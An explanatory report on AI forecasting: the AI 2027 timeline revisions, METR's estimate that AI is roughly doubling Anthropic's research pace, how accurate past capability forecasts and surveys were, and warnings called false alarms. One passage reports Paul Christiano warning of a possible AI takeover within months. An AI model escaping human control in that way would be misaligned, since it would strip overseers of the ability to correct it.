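In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that AI was advancing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, responded that authors who called something "AI 2027" and now expected 2030 should change the branding.

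Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to around 2030. Krishnan counted three because he started from the most likely year, 2027, instead of the median. Still, Krishnan had a point about the title. The team had explained in blog posts that its medians were later than 2027, but most people who hear of a forecast never read the blog posts. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the front page of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been the authors' "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians had been somewhat later.

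At the end of December, the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland's median forecast moved by only about two years, from 2030 to early 2032.

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated how fast events had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. For example, they had predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two or three months after publication. It took about six months, so on this measure events moved at half the predicted speed or less. Across all the numerical predictions, they estimated that events had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and they thought most of their other predictions were on pace.

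In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure hides large differences:

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
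|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's value | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Growth in AI's time horizon, according to the central run of the model | Set at 1 | 1.04 |
| Growth in AI's time horizon, according to the team's mistaken graph | Set at 1 | 0.66 |

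The last two rows measure the same AI progress. AI 2027 either predicted the pace correctly or predicted it a third too fast, depending on which of its two curves counts as the prediction.

Coding uplift was much further behind, at only about 17% of what the story predicted, the team estimated. Uplift matters more than most of the other measures because the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research. A company can build data centres and raise its benchmark scores on schedule without getting much closer to AI that does this. The team did choose a cautious headline figure. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%.

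A few months earlier, an outside reader had judged the forecast more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, put events about one month behind the story. If five months of the story took six months in reality, events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace. But the post described these predictions as the easiest to verify, and the authors had made them only about four months ahead. Their accuracy shows that the authors understood the AI of early 2025 well. It is weaker evidence for the forecast of what happens after AI automates coding, which nobody had been able to observe.

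### The dates move forward

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April and subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

New models from three companies had continued the fast growth in time horizons, so the forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each, so about a third of his revision came from his changed judgement about the target.

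The team also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept insisting that automated AI research was close, while noting that many other researchers expected it to take longer.

In July, the authors raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, moved their medians a little earlier again, and wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident". Their next revision, less than three months later, was much larger.

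### METR's report on Anthropic

The main reason for that revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's AI was improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI itself.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

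| METR's estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of improvement, as a multiple of its pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Growth in AECI scores under other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth in AECI scores when all developers are included | 1.4 | |
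| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

The figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies'. The estimates also apply only to well-specified tasks with answers a computer can grade, and much real research is messier than that.

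Chan and Huamani (2026) write in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck on progress, which counts against Newman's argument about Amdahl's law. However, AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

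Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and would even be a good reason for a company worried about the speed of AI development. But without this evidence, readers can examine the benchmark trend and mostly have to take the claim about its cause on trust.

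METR also disclosed some reasons to treat it with caution. According to Bot Mutiny, one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future for criticising the redactions.

In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, and it found that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

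### What a doubling would mean

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

AI improves through better software and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units a year to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress is three times as fast as before.

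Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power is unchanged, tripling output takes nine times as much work (3²). Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold speedup.

In August, Kokotajlo's middle estimate of coding uplift was 2. Uplift for research work as a whole should, if anything, be lower than for coding alone, so if Cotra's figure is right, Kokotajlo's was too low by a factor of at least five.

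But the result depends heavily on METR's estimate of the pace. If *a* is the pace as a multiple of the old one, the same assumptions require (2*a* − 1)² times as much work, before any allowance for harder ideas:

| Pace of progress | Required speedup of researchers |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 25 |

METR's range runs from researchers being about 2.6 times as fast, close to what Kokotajlo already assumed, to more than the uplift of 20 he associated with an Automated Coder. METR considers both ends plausible, so a forecaster who accepts its report could reasonably change their mind a little or a lot.

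### Back to 2027

The AI 2027 team revised its forecasts considerably. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless AI was deliberately slowed down. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

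They calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. METR's numbers give roughly the same result, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. In the original story, AI reaches that level about five months later, in spring 2027. So the measure that had looked furthest behind the forecast in February now appeared to be ahead of it. AI's help to researchers may have grown abruptly during 2026, or the February estimate may have been too low. The evidence that might settle this is among the material Anthropic removed.

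In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The apparent speedup could mean that the forecasters were unlucky, that METR's estimate is too high, or that the model was wrong. The team concluded that the model was wrong but could not establish why. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt, whose caution had influenced Kokotajlo's inputs, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

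To get new dates, the team used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the extra speedup from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
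| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic and several depend on METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early.

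The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. The team got it by taking a model that had just failed badly and keeping only the runs that happened to match the November surprise. Those runs have unusual combinations of inputs, and a model that was wrong about November may be just as wrong about what follows. The dates moved later when the team also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026.

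The authors admitted that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also called for AI companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, whereas in April 2025 they had presented *AI 2027* as a forecast and explicitly not as a recommendation. This call may make readers wonder whether a wish for urgent action has influenced the dates. In 2025 the authors were willing to publish later dates, which is some evidence against that.

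### Who changed their minds

Paul Christiano was already warning in September of an irreversible loss of control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano later gave a more specific timeframe in a podcast with Patel, describing a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause. His view of METR's findings is not entirely independent, because METR began as a project at the research centre he founded.

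Patel also shortened his timeline. Earlier in 2026, he had put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. This makes his change of mind more useful as evidence, because anyone can check a mathematical proof and the case doesn't depend on material that Anthropic removed.

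On 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article in the defence trade publication Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. This is far below the AI 2027 team's forecast, but a one-in-five chance within about two years would still be enough to justify a good deal of preparation.

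The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between them, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worrying that some people were overreacting. He also thought that anyone who changed their mind because of METR had been ignoring earlier evidence. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

He is right that the information was already available. But Anthropic sells AI and was preparing to sell shares, so people had reasons to discount its estimates. METR had no such stake and had looked at the data itself, so its report was worth more than another statement from the company, even though readers couldn't see most of the evidence.

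### Did public revision help or hurt trust?

The medians have moved back and forth since 2025, although the milestone has changed too:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
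| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The evidence on whether this helped or hurt trust is mostly anecdotal. Krishnan's reaction suggests it hurt trust with at least one official. But the forecast kept its audience, and its 2026 revisions drew wide attention even after the dates had slipped.

The authors have admitted that they communicated their uncertainty poorly. This probably damaged the forecast's credibility more than the revisions did. If readers had known the authors' medians in April 2025, a later revision of a year or two would have looked unremarkable. Instead, readers who thought the authors had promised AGI in 2027 saw the revision as a failed prediction.

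A good forecaster may also revise a date in one direction and then the other. A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to move the date later should move it later today, so the next revision should be about equally likely to go either way. A long series of revisions in the same direction would be more suspicious than a reversal.

The size of the revisions is a better reason for concern. If a forecaster starts with a probability *p* and updates correctly, the squared changes in that probability should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. Starting from 50%, this total is 0.25. A change of 20 percentage points contributes 0.2², or 0.04, so about six changes of that size would be normal.

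In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. That suggests roughly 20% by the end of 2027, and for a 20% forecast the squared changes in probability should total 0.16 on average. By November, he thought an even harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027, so his probability for the Automated Coder must have risen to at least 50%. That change, squared, is at least 0.09, more than half of the expected total in less than three months. Such a jump is reasonable if METR's report was exceptionally informative. Otherwise, Lifland was either much too doubtful in August or too easily persuaded in November.

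Frequent revisions to AI 2027's forecast let readers ask how much the forecasters have changed their minds. Nobody can work this out for most people who make public predictions about AI, because they never give a probability. But a government can't easily use a forecast as a schedule if it can move by years between August and November. It is more useful as a reason to prepare for early dates while expecting that they may be wrong.

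The return to 2027 should not count as a success for the original scenario either, because the November post is another forecast. AI 2027 deserves credit for the predictions that came true, such as OpenAI's revenue, and perhaps for the acceleration at Anthropic if METR's estimate holds up. But it would be as hasty to declare the forecasters right because their dates moved forward as it was to dismiss them when the dates moved back.

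## How accurate forecasts of AI capability have been

The field's pioneers were far too optimistic, but over the past four years most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Critics often say that AI forecasts are always too early, because experts have been promising human-level machines since the 1950s and missing the date. Most of the dates in *AI 2027* are still ahead, so it can't yet be used to test that claim. But the dates in many older forecasts have passed, and since 2022 several groups have collected and scored predictions about AI.

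### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many old AI predictions to their original sources and placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, 24 years away.

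Some of the most famous examples of overoptimistic AI forecasts are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face jobs. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

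A 1972 survey is better evidence than individual quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so about three in five predictions were too early. The rest were not, although they were made near the height of optimism about AI.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser found no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005. About 70% of the individual predictions in the collection he examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one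 interviewer's subjects in 2011 and 2012. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that experts have always predicted that human-level AI was near. They were very optimistic during one early period, but for about thirty years afterward most of them made no such predictions.

### Scoring a forecast

Fixing the questions in advance and scoring every answer is a fairer test than looking back at old quotations, because people remember the silliest ones. The largest attempt to do this for threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, including experts in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments,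 mostly on geopolitical questions.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
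| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. The usual way to measure how badly a forecast went is the Brier score, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes as the standard in such tournaments. For a yes-or-no question, it is

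(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

AI reached the gold standard at the Olympiad, so the outcome counts as 1. A forecaster who gave this a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and one who gave it 8.6% gets about 0.84. Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned. If AI had fallen short, the same two forecasters would have scored about 0.0005 and 0.007, close to the perfect score of 0.

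Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts did much better on AI, but under the Brier score, small losses on other questions can offset that lead. Suppose a superforecaster gives each of a series of unlikely events a 2% chance, an expert gives each 10%, and none occurs. The superforecaster scores better by slightly less than 0.01 on each question, so about twelve such questions cancel the expert's lead of 0.12 on the Olympiad. Many of the tournament's questions did concern unlikely events that never happened. A good overall score is therefore a poor guide to who will notice a rare, large change.

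The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants, expert or not, beat neither rule, although they easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

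The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. Experts in that field were the most optimistic. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The AI experts in this tournament, by contrast, underestimated progress in their own field.

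### What AI researchers expected

Far more AI experts have answered surveys than have entered tournaments. Since 2016, the organisation AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. For its 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 of them, offered payment and avoided mentioning risk in the invitation. In total, 2,778 people (about 15%) took part.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report how the combined forecasts moved:

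| Survey | Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But their forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had based the general forecast on their views of particular skills, the two should have moved by more similar amounts. The thirteen-year change may reflect a shift in mood as much as new reasoning.

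The form of the question also affects the forecast. The organisers asked half the respondents how likely success was by certain years, and the other half in which year success would reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years. The published date combines both groups' answers. It also depends on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

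A change in the median forecast from 2060 to 2047 doesn't show whether the surveys are accurate. Researchers now think their earlier forecasts were too late, but the new ones could be the wrong ones. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates and not act on the exact numbers.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics within 27 years, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000). The next survey, in December 2024, put the date slightly later, at about 2054. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation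 could take several years. If the result holds, it came about three years after the 2023 survey. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A median of 2050 doesn't rule out 2026, and some respondents must have given early dates a fair chance. But other forecasters also expected a longer wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. The median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or give substantial help with one, by 2040. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution stands. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such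 progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Who came closest in 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely and expect it to advance fast have done better on shorter-term forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most found it through social media or the newsletter of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped analyse the results. Half the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this turning out extremely badly above 10%.

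They predicted the best scores that AI would reach on five tests by the end of 2025:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
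| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts in the survey were almost exact. AI progress clearly exceeded two others and fell slightly short of one. Some respondents had help because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the top SWE-bench score to about 72%. Still, people who expected very fast AI progress over the year were about right.

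The FrontierMath forecasts also varied with who was asked. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's enthusiasts expected a top score of 40% by the end of 2025. Later in 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the expert panel expected less, even though they had more recent information and were forecasting a year further ahead. By September 2026, the top score was 94%.

Todd gives two reasons for this mistake. AI began improving faster in 2024, and since nobody knew whether this would last, Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. When AI improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Five doublings take a score from 2% to 64%, so a test can look almost impossible for AI a year or two before AI masters it.

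The panel's forecasts of time horizons were also too low. Most members expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

Todd scored several groups' forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though it predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were only slightly so. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

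Todd's rule that executives' predictions take up to three times as long as they say is a useful correction to the idea that their dates are pure marketing. But a delay of that proportion is a small error only when the forecast is short. If the rule held for a promise of AGI in two years, AGI would arrive in two to six years, and a government might choose quite different policies for two years than for six. Todd also arrived at the rule after seeing the results, so it hasn't yet passed a test on new forecasts.

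### Revenue, growth and jobs

Forecasters have erred in both directions on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They have underestimated company revenue. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks an outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but the main cause was that respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold. Superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected by forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

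Cautious forecasts were more accurate about the economy as a whole. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public worry about technology. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

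AI companies' revenue can grow fast while the economy stays mostly unchanged. Annual revenue of $100 billion is very large for two young companies but only about a third of one per cent of US output (around $30 trillion). Even a capable system has to find buyers, who then have to reorganise their work around it, and benchmark scores don't measure how long that takes. Geoffrey Hinton's well-known 2016 prediction about radiologists underestimated this delay.

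The cautious forecasters deserve only limited credit for predicting that little would change by 2026. Their forecast was the same as the tournament's no-change rule, which is hard to beat over short periods. It also doesn't help decide between the two sides, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2029 and someone who expects it never to do so would both have predicted a fairly normal 2026.

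Forecasts of dangerous abilities are harder to judge. AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. They underestimated the risk, which is the kind of error that matters most for safety, but this was only one question, and the outcome depended on OpenAI's assessment of its own products.

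### From test scores to superintelligence

Forecasters made nearly all of these predictions between 2022 and 2025, and their errors are not independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to underestimate progress on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad together, so the four errors may be little more evidence than one. Experts generally expected too much of AI from 1957 to 1973 and too little over the past four years. Neither period is long enough to support a rule about which way experts err, and progress could slow again.

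Who scores the forecasts also matters. The tournament's organisers set their questions before anyone knew the answers. Todd reviewed forecasts afterwards, including some informal ones, and has argued since March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Todd included forecasts that missed, and these were embarrassingly cautious, but someone with longer timelines might have chosen other predictions to review. AI Digest's respondents chose to take part, and the *AI 2027* team helped produce both the survey and the analysis.

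Definitions can make forecasts hard to compare or score, even in well-run tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares several of the superforecasters' answers. Their median chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists was about 21%, but in a survey after the tournament, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. The second probability should be higher because the deadline is twenty years later, unless they expected Bostrom to announce AGI too soon. However, the later survey used a more demanding definition, under which AI could cheaply replace human labour or have a similarly large effect on the world economy. Companies also change definitions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories during 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts about it.

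The hardest inference is from accuracy about test scores to accuracy about superintelligence. So far, people who forecast AI well over two or three years disagree about what comes later. If they agreed, a government could give their long-range views more weight. In the tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about long-run dangers. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean, as Lifland and Ege Erdil do. Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

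The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, while the AI experts gave 9%, although only five of them answered. If he does, the experts will score better by about 0.15. Otherwise, the superforecasters will be ahead by less than 0.01, which will be weak evidence of who understood AI better.

Even a correct forecast of AGI would leave open what happens next. The AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought that computers would soon play chess brilliantly, and many believed that a program able to do so would have captured the core of human intelligence. Computers did come to play brilliantly, about thirty years late, but the belief about intelligence was wrong, because the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. Similarly, someone who predicted AI's scores in mathematics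 to within a percentage point could still be just as wrong about superintelligence.

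## Warnings of harm from AI that are called false alarms

Critics who say that AI experts keep raising false alarms tend to cite the same few episodes. Some of these were false alarms, but in others the warning was partly right, its deadline has not passed, or it was too vague to check.

| Who warned, and of what | Probability or deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists, because AI will read scans better | "Completely obvious" within 5 years, perhaps 10 | Wrong about the job, late but partly right about the scans |
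| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse its model GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | None | False alarm about GPT-2, correct about later models |
| Signatories of the pause letter, March 2023: AI could pose profound risks to humanity | None | Too vague to judge |
| Signatories of the extinction statement, May 2023: AI poses a risk of extinction | None | Too vague to judge |
| Various experts, 2023 and 2024: AI fakes could disrupt the 2024 elections | The 2024 elections | Mostly a false alarm |
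| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Within 5 years, no probability | Undecided until 2030 |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking ability | None for an attack | Correct about exploiting flaws, unclear about finding them, undecided about the harm |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of fairly coherent text, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale, such as misleading news articles, impersonations, faked social media posts, spam and phishing messages.

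When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it described its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It gave no probability or date for any harm. It expected that other researchers could build the same thing, so it hoped only to gain time. People often remember OpenAI calling the model "too dangerous to release", but the announcement didn't use that phrase.

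OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August, it wrote that malicious use of the latest version could still change its plans. By November, its research partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, slightly higher than the 6.72 for the next largest version. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full model.

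OpenAI lifted its precaution after nine months, so the preparedness paradox doesn't complicate this case. Anyone could then use GPT-2 for spam or propaganda, but no wave of either followed. The warning was therefore a false alarm about GPT-2, though it did little harm. MIT Technology Review reported that the delay and the partnerships had helped OpenAI anticipate malicious uses.

In November 2019, OpenAI correctly expected that people would misuse language models more once the models wrote more reliably and coherently. In 2024, it reported shutting down covert influence campaigns from Russia, China and Iran that were using its newer models.

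### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but added, "It might be 10 years".

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read medical images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on image recognition, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work.

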